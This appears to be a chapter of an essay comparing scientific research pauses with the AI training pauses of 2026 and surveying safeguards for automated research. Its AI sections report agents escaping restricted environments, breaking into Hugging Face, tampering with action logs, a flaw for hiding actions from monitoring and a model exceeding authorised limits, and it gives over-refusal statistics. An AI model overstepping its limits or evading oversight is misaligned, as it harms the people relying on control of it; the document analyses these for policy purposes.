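The halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Risky experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few kinds of experiment remained off limits. Suitable bacteria did not exist yet, so the microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year making a strain. The National Institutes of Health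 (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1979, after experiments and experience had revealed no harm.

According to Berg, scientists everywhere observed the halt. Few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, who had made one of the first usable carriers for foreign DNA, gave it only to scientists who promised not to use it for experiments he thought dangerous.

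The rules came under more strain once there was money to be made. In 1978 several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, to satisfy the rules. The company Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which the NIH rules did not cover, and made human insulin first.

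Asilomar made precautions a normal part of genetic engineering, but it is unclear whether the halt prevented an accident. The harm that Berg's group feared never appeared, either because the precautions worked or because the danger never existed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called it a mistake. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so we can learn about accidents from Asilomar but very little about misuse.

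### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory or that someone would repeat the work to cause harm.

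The groups had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. It wanted the government to pass the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it, but nobody had a workable way to do this. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so withholding the methods could still limit what Bostrom calls a data hazard, but not the idea hazard.

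Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments in January 2012. The following month a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the American board reviewed revised versions, which made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of Fouchier's virus, and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper abroad, and then granted it. Both papers appeared by the end of June, after the dispute had delayed publication of the methods by about half a year.

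The halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year, continuing after the dispute had ended, because the researchers wanted time to explain the work and governments wanted time to write rules for it. The researchers ended the halt in January 2013, although those who relied on US funding waited for new funding rules the next month.

The second pause followed several safety lapses in American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Staff at one agency may have breathed in live anthrax, the same agency sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved the disputed experiments, but in October the White House stopped funding work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and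 that the NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

The US funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. The pause and the review applied only to federally funded research, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could carry on throughout. In 2019 American officials let Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work resume.

President Trump ordered a third halt on 5 May 2025, partly because of the disputed view that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. His order stopped federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it at home until the government had a new policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In July *Nature* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis research very different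 from the ferret experiments. The order's 120-day deadline for the new policy passed in September 2025 without one.

The effects of the three halts depended heavily on who defined their scope. In 2012, researchers stopped a few experiments that they understood very well. Officials used wider definitions that included ordinary work, and then had to choose between granting exceptions and stopping research that nobody had meant to stop.

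### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

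A group of scientists asked others in the field not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence appeared that the organisms would be safe. Some members of the group gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell. The group wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these can make long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce.

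This halt came unusually early. The authors thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade and a large investment, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished project or a product. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the boundary should lie.

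The hard case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Chemists want one because it would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some researchers would stop before building one. Others think that restricting work so far from any organism would hinder useful chemistry and do little for safety.

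As of 2026, nobody has made mirror life, and the halt holds because the few people capable of working towards it accept the argument for stopping. They have not yet had to turn down anything tempting. That will change if a mirror ribosome becomes commercially valuable, because a laboratory could then take most of the dangerous steps for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. In 2026, however, some companies lost control of their own systems. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead set up a message board, reached the internet, broke into the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with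 the records of their actions.

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether.

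| Company | What stopped | For how long | What ended it, or will end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and much other use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests and repairs |
| OpenAI, late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given | Not announced |
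| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Expiry of the period |

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed further flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected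 its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI had already finished GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for research.

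### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more general slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier", which he linked to the open letter of that name. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

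He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time. He compared studying the dangers of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thought researchers could learn from the ways present models misbehave. A useful test for any moratorium is whether researchers can use the time it gives them. The scientists at Asilomar used it to write rules and develop weaker bacteria, while the virologists who paused their work in 2012 spent most of the time arguing.

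Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with rivals such as China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

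In November, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from that month to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his claim that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

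Six weeks is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that he had said could greatly reduce the risk. METR examined Anthropic's data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company working at double speed would still get through 77 per cent more in a year than it did the year before, even if it stopped completely for six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic and would make up some of the delay.

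The 14-day rule has a clearer purpose, since it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The statistician Olle Häggström, who wants the laboratories to stop altogether, thinks it absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of self-improvement from very dangerous AI. On that assumption, a 14-day delay per generation would add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the time he asked for in September. Both versions would exempt safety work, so somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work.

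*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blogger believes the company did move something. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. Outside evaluators could verify such a delay, but according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

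### Resistance to a slowdown

Some opponents think a slowdown is unnecessary. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions, and Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagrees with calls for a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that Nvidia makes its money by supplying the companies racing to develop AI. It also mentions former White House adviser David Sacks's 2025 accusation that Anthropic stirs up fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors.

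Supporters also face a practical obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This legal question affects the choice between the two companies' plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation but still describes stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would get there first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set thresholds of ability, and regulators could block the training of models that crossed them without better safeguards.

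OpenAI relies more on agreement among the companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers promise not to pass common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the plan does not specify who would verify the limits or any penalty for crossing them.

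OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for shared standards from the company's own experience. Its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a laboratory that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same. Joliot-Curie's team faced the same problem in 1939, when it doubted that everybody would keep to a pact. A government with the power to enforce a pause would solve this problem, but Chan and colleagues warn that it could slow every company except a favoured one.

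### Stopping a subject and stopping a researcher

In the three biological cases, scientists put certain hazardous experiments off limits and carried on with other research. The AI companies instead held back the training, release or use of systems that do research, which delays discoveries those systems would have made on any subject, whether useful or dangerous.

A pause in training also leaves existing models in use. OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts five days after training resumed. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the day Anthropic announced its delay, it also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography. Two major encryption standards rely on that kind of mathematics. The delay may have improved the security of the next model, but it did not slow such discoveries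 by current models.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Visibility of the work | Commercial stakes | Clarity of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few | High, because scientists shared materials | Small at first | Uncertain, later judged small |
| Dangerous virus research | Dozens, in several countries | Good where governments fund it | Small | Disputed among specialists |
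| Mirror life | None yet, few close | High for now | Small for cells, larger for mirror molecules | Wide agreement, no direct evidence |
| AI training, 2026 | A handful at the frontier, others months behind | Low | Enormous | Real incidents, disputed forecasts |

Scientists restrained themselves most when little money was at stake. In 1974 they began a seven-month pause, giving up publications and the chance to be first, because several leaders of their small field had signed a letter asking them to. Once insulin became a product, a company chose a method that the rules did not cover.

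The number of groups able to do the research explains less about the differences between pauses than one might expect. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model, fewer than the laboratories that could alter a flu virus, yet their pauses were the shortest. These companies are so closely matched that one can lose its lead in a few weeks, and open-weight models follow within months. The clarity of the danger doesn't explain the differences well either. Berg's group stopped over a danger that was mostly conjecture, while OpenAI resumed training 11 days after a real escape. With only four cases, and factors that tend to occur together, nobody can say how much each factor matters.

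*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, reaches a similar judgement from a longer list of abandoned technologies, including weapons programmes. Countries and firms found it easier to give up a technology when it needed many years of work with no profitable stage along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first condition applies to mirror cells, but it applies least to AI, because companies can sell every intermediate model.

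### Whether pauses work or only postpone

One reading of this record is that pauses work when few people can do the research. Berg's letter succeeded because its signers and their acquaintances made up most of the field, and the appeal against creating mirror life has held for the same reason. A group that withdraws also delays a discovery far more when it has one rival than when it has a hundred. If this reading is right, the time to ask for a halt is early, before the skill spreads or a market forms.

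The other reading is that pauses mostly delay research. The deferred DNA experiments went ahead under Asilomar's rules or their successors, and *Science* and *Nature* printed the flu papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka resumed their work, OpenAI resumed training, and Anthropic plans to do so in January. Mirror life is the only case here in which a whole line of work has stayed stopped, and that work has not yet reached the point where stopping would be painful.

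The pauses that have ended delayed research rather than ending it, but several produced something that lasted after the work resumed, such as weaker bacteria, a system of review, or repaired software. By contrast, the American halt of 2025 began with a deadline for a new policy. When the deadline passed, the research was still suspended and the rules meant to replace the suspension did not exist.

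The record may also understate how often restraint has succeeded. Maas argues that people remember the weapons that appeared and overlook the ones that nobody built. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea goes unrecorded, but so would anyone who quietly continued during a pause, and there is no way to tell which group is larger.

The call by 38 people to halt work on mirror life depends on the fact that making the organism would take a decade of expensive work, which only a few people have the skills to do. If automated research systems shorten that time or supply those skills, the halt will need the consent of many more people than those 38.

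## Keeping automated research systems away from dangerous subjects

Some scientists have called on their colleagues to leave mirror life alone. As AI does more of the research, developers can also try to keep their systems away from such subjects. They can control what a system learns, which requests it answers, who may use it and which projects it may start. Suppliers can control access to the materials it needs, and reviewers can read its results before publication.

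Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, point out that biological oversight has long relied on visible checkpoints. Funders read proposals, biosafety committees review laboratory plans, journals can reject papers, and companies that make DNA to order can check customers' requests. A dangerous ability inside an AI model is harder to see, and other research groups may have adopted the model before a conventional review begins.

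### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Evo 2 is an AI model that learned from DNA by predicting the next letter of a sequence, much as a chatbot learns from text. It can help identify harmful mutations and can design sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes, but its developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when asked for viruses that infect humans, the model produced only random DNA.

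Arc released the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), code and training data, so it could not rely on supervising users later. Leaving hazardous data out of training was one of the few precautions that would apply to every copy.

Removing the viruses from Evo 2's training data also made the model less useful to people who fight disease. Trump and colleagues note that the removal weakened its predictions about human viruses, which might otherwise help researchers judge whether a new mutation matters. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, says that biosafety concerns and technical problems have together limited earlier models in that field.

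Developers decide for themselves which dangerous subjects to exclude from their systems. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and the agents that American law controls most strictly from its training data, and that the public server for AlphaFold 3 refuses predictions for certain viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer's own developers kept human viruses in their training data and judged the risk low, partly because these made up only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in it. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models that were also trained on human pathogens, and argues that this is acceptable because the models analyse sequences and do not write new ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but they come from developers assessing their own models.

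The best measurements of how well exclusion works come from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. A list of keywords picked out about 8 per cent of the documents, and in one version a small AI model then read some of those and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training did. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge.

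The filtered models knew little of this biology and performed as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the original training. But O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much. They also tested only small models and used only multiple-choice questions.

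Filtering does not stop a model from using information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore connect its model to a library of sensitive knowledge only for trusted researchers. In their tests, filtering worked better when combined with a second method that disrupts the model's handling of harmful material, though no combination withstood every attack.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It worked better than document filtering and became more effective as models grew, but the experiments covered models only up to about 7 billion parameters. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the filter removes text related to a dangerous subject and cannot pick out only the text that teaches a dangerous skill. It also says much larger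 models might learn a skill from the few examples that slip through.

Filtering training data removes dangerous knowledge that people have already written down, but a system that can do research may work some of it out again, as human researchers would if everyone forgot it. Filtering therefore protects better against a model that repeats dangerous knowledge than against one that discovers it.

### Refusing requests

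Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many run a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and flags suspicious ones. Both safeguards let some dangerous requests through and block some legitimate work.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how many harmless questions a safeguard can block. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out, the company redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a weaker model. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. If every question it unblocked was harmless, at least that share of the earlier switches had been mistakes. The figure does not measure how many dangerous questions got through before or after the change.

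False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous questions are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 99 dangerous questions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. Half of the flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless question in 10,000.

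Even a low refusal rate can disrupt an automated research system, which may make hundreds of requests in one project. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a LessWrong post about a model from late 2025, reports that the model refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests in sensitive areas, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If refusals were independent, a project of 500 such requests would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one refusal at the higher rate and a 22 per cent chance at the lower. One refusal may stop the project unless the system can ask a person for help.

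Training a model to refuse less often can also make it more helpful to people with malicious aims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports pre-release tests, compares several models on computer-security tasks without the extra safeguards in the versions customers use. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous tasks more often than the other models did, and it refused malicious tasks least often. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for its security classifiers while it works on reducing false alarms.

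### Vetting the people who ask

A company that knows who is asking can answer questions it would refuse from a stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms. Fable is open to the public and will not do certain tasks in biology and computer security, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and goes to approved users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations whose biological research runs into the safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Rosalind Biodefense, for trusted developers and government partners who work on biodefence and public health.

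Vetting requires the company to judge the person asking rather than the question. It has to decide who is trustworthy, and it may favour its large customers and its own government. Trump and colleagues would start instead with the people who can reduce the danger, including diagnostic laboratories, biosafety officers, public-health agencies, the teams that screen DNA orders, and scientists in regions where an outbreak would do the most harm. Many of them work for institutions with no existing relationship with an AI company.

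Vetting can also approve someone untrustworthy, as it did with Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. A company can limit the damage by giving each user access only for a stated project and by keeping records, but these limits will again delay some honest researchers whose work changes direction.

### Deciding when a model needs these restrictions

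Companies decide how strict to be partly by testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

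The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of levels. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

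Nobody can measure these abilities directly without helping someone make a weapon, so companies rely on substitutes such as tests of related knowledge. The randomised trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, but it used models from mid-2025. Companies therefore have to act without being sure of the risk. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training.

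In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Doubt had been enough to trigger stronger protection in 2025, but it was not enough to put Mythos 5 over the higher threshold. Anthropic still gave the public version expanded biological safeguards.

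Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialists.

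Both companies' thresholds measure what a model could do for someone who wants a weapon, but not how often a system working on medicines or pesticides would accidentally find something dangerous.

### Approving and recording projects

A university can require its biosafety committee to approve an experiment before anyone starts. An organisation that uses automated research systems could require similar approval, and could list what each system may do without it. It could also check a system's work more closely than a person's. In their paper on measuring AI research automation, Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit, and that AI agents can be monitored continuously in a way that people would not accept.

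Human review is difficult because automated research systems produce so much work to check. The robotic chemistry system Maria laid out 384 experiments in half an hour, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 32 hours. Chan and colleagues warn that automated researchers can generate more experiments, code and decisions than people can review, and that people may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot mistakes. AI systems can help with the review, but somebody must then check those systems too.

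Approval also does not guarantee that a system will stay within its project. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had set. They also find that current reporting laws either cover companies' internal use of AI for AI research poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

One response is to build checks into the research itself. *Agentic AI for trustworthy synthetic microbial genomics* proposes a process for designing microbial DNA in which each sequence must pass biological and governance checks and carry a record of its origin. Such a process would help an honest laboratory catch mistakes and let outsiders reconstruct what happened, but it would do little about a laboratory that chose not to use it.

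### Controlling materials and equipment

A dangerous biological design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, which usually requires DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. This screening does not depend on which AI system, if any, produced the design.

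*From prompts to genomes*, which discusses AI-designed DNA, notes that the further a sequence departs from anything in nature, the less its similarity to known sequences reveals about what it does, so people have to test its function. Trump and colleagues cite a 2025 study in *Science* showing that AI protein-design tools can weaken screening, and that screeners can improve their software if they get an early warning and something to test it on. This is a good reason to give screeners access to a new design tool before its general release.

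There was little law on screening synthetic DNA orders at the end of 2025. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. No federal law required every seller to screen. British guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission had only just proposed making screening a legal duty. In July 2026, a paper by Trump and colleagues still cited a call for a common global baseline.

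Even if the American government revived the rule, tying it to federal money would leave privately funded laboratories free to use any supplier, just as privately funded virus research could continue during the American pauses.

The owner of a robotic laboratory that works for outside clients could screen their experiments for dangerous research. Every experiment passes through the laboratory's equipment and leaves a record of the materials used, so the owner can refuse some work and investigate afterwards. But most of the steps in a dangerous project are also steps in ordinary research, and the owner may see only some of them. Some discoveries, such as a weakness in an encryption method, need no special materials, so there is no shipment to inspect.

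### Reviewing results before release

Reviewers can also hold back a finished result or model. The July 2026 preprint *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* used Evo 2 to look for worrying features in DNA from mixed samples. The paper is public, but its code and data are available only on request, to people who pass a review. The American biosecurity board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011. A small research group that handles requests itself may not have the time or expertise to judge the people who send them.

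Trump and colleagues propose an "embargo window" for whole models, between the moment a developer recognises a worrying ability and the general release. Their example is Anthropic's staged release of Mythos for computer security. A White House order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, but it covers only computer security. Because assessing a biological risk can take weeks or months, the proposal would end an embargo when certain work is finished, such as an update to the software that screens DNA orders, rather than on a fixed date.

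They also want the developer to say at the start what evidence would permit release and who will decide, and to publish afterwards what changed. Without those rules, an embargo could protect the company from competitors or legal liability while doing little for safety, and outsiders could not tell it from one that improved safety.

### Recognising danger in advance

Most of these checks assume that someone can recognise a dangerous project when it starts. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-discovery software could also propose thousands of molecules it predicted would be extremely toxic, including known chemical weapons. They had tried this for a conference about the misuse of science and did not make any of the molecules. They admitted that they had been naive about how others might misuse their work.

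These were only predictions, and making a toxic chemical takes skill and materials. But a review of the company's research subject would have found drug discovery, which nobody wants to forbid. McMillan and Abelson had thought their 1940 paper just as harmless.

Developers can program a system to stop and ask a person when an intermediate result crosses a limit, such as a certain level of predicted toxicity. This works for dangers that somebody has thought to measure, but an unforeseen danger will become apparent only after the system has made the discovery, if at all.

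Even then, a company can keep the result secret, which gave more time than never looking in the example of the five groups. But the company has to notice the danger first, and each person or system that reads the result is another way for it to leak.

Dangers that nobody recognises also weaken the common argument that several imperfect checks add up to a strong one. Suppose that each of four checks misses 30 per cent of dangerous projects. If they fail independently, fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous projects get past all four. But if 20 per cent of dangerous projects look harmless to every check, and each check still misses 30 per cent of the rest, about 21 per cent get through. Adding another similar check would hardly lower that figure. The checks therefore need to look for different things. For example, a test of what a molecule does can catch a project that a review of its subject would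 miss.

### What a list of forbidden subjects reveals

To enforce a restriction, someone has to write down what is off limits, and readers of a precise list can see where experts think the danger lies. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 biology documents available only to researchers who register for access. Those documents are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, and a filter built from the dangerous material itself would need much stricter protection.

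Broad restrictions reveal less than narrow ones about which subjects are considered dangerous. When Fable 5 passed on nearly every biology question, a user learned nothing about which parts of biology worried Anthropic. Narrowing the restriction helps honest users but makes the remaining boundary more informative. Flerov similarly inferred from the missing papers on fission that there was a secret. Breit's committee avoided much of this problem by making its finer judgements in private. An AI company can do the same by publishing the general subject that it restricts and letting independent auditors inspect the detailed rules.

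### Harmless findings that combine

A reviewer who approves findings one at a time may miss a danger that comes from combining two of them. A set of 1,000 findings contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a set of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Almost all will be harmless or meaningless, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of findings, and automated research produces findings quickly.

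Trump and colleagues expect that the riskiest future systems may link ordinary-looking steps, such as literature searches, design, simulation and troubleshooting of failed experiments. They want reviewers to examine the whole chain, whereas traditional oversight has often examined pieces of it. The same problem affects data, because large collections of DNA from unregulated organisms may add to a model's dangerous abilities once a developer combines them.

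An AI system could search for dangerous combinations faster than any committee. But the search would produce a catalogue of hazardous knowledge, so only a few closely supervised organisations should run it, and they could warn others in general terms.

### The costs to defenders and the limits of voluntary rules

People who develop vaccines, detect outbreaks or screen DNA need much of the knowledge that an attacker would want. Each restriction therefore weakens some defenses, and it mostly inconveniences honest people because most users are honest. This puts pressure on companies to loosen their rules, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 about two months after release. Giving vetted defenders more access reduces the problem, but only for those the company knows about and accepts.

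An attacker can look for a model whose developer never adopted the restriction. No rule required Arc to leave viruses out of Evo 2's training data, and other developers have chosen to include them. A company's refusals apply only to its own products, and open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by only months. So a restriction by the leading companies mostly delays misuse, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the delay to strengthen vaccines, screening or other protection.

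A rule covering every DNA supplier would apply to buyers regardless of which AI model they used, but every country that sells DNA would have to adopt it. Trump and colleagues want qualified institutions outside a developer's home country to help review biological AI, since outbreaks cross borders. They concede that waiting for a perfect treaty would leave the decisions to companies, and propose starting with small trials. One trial would test how a new model strains DNA screening before its public release.
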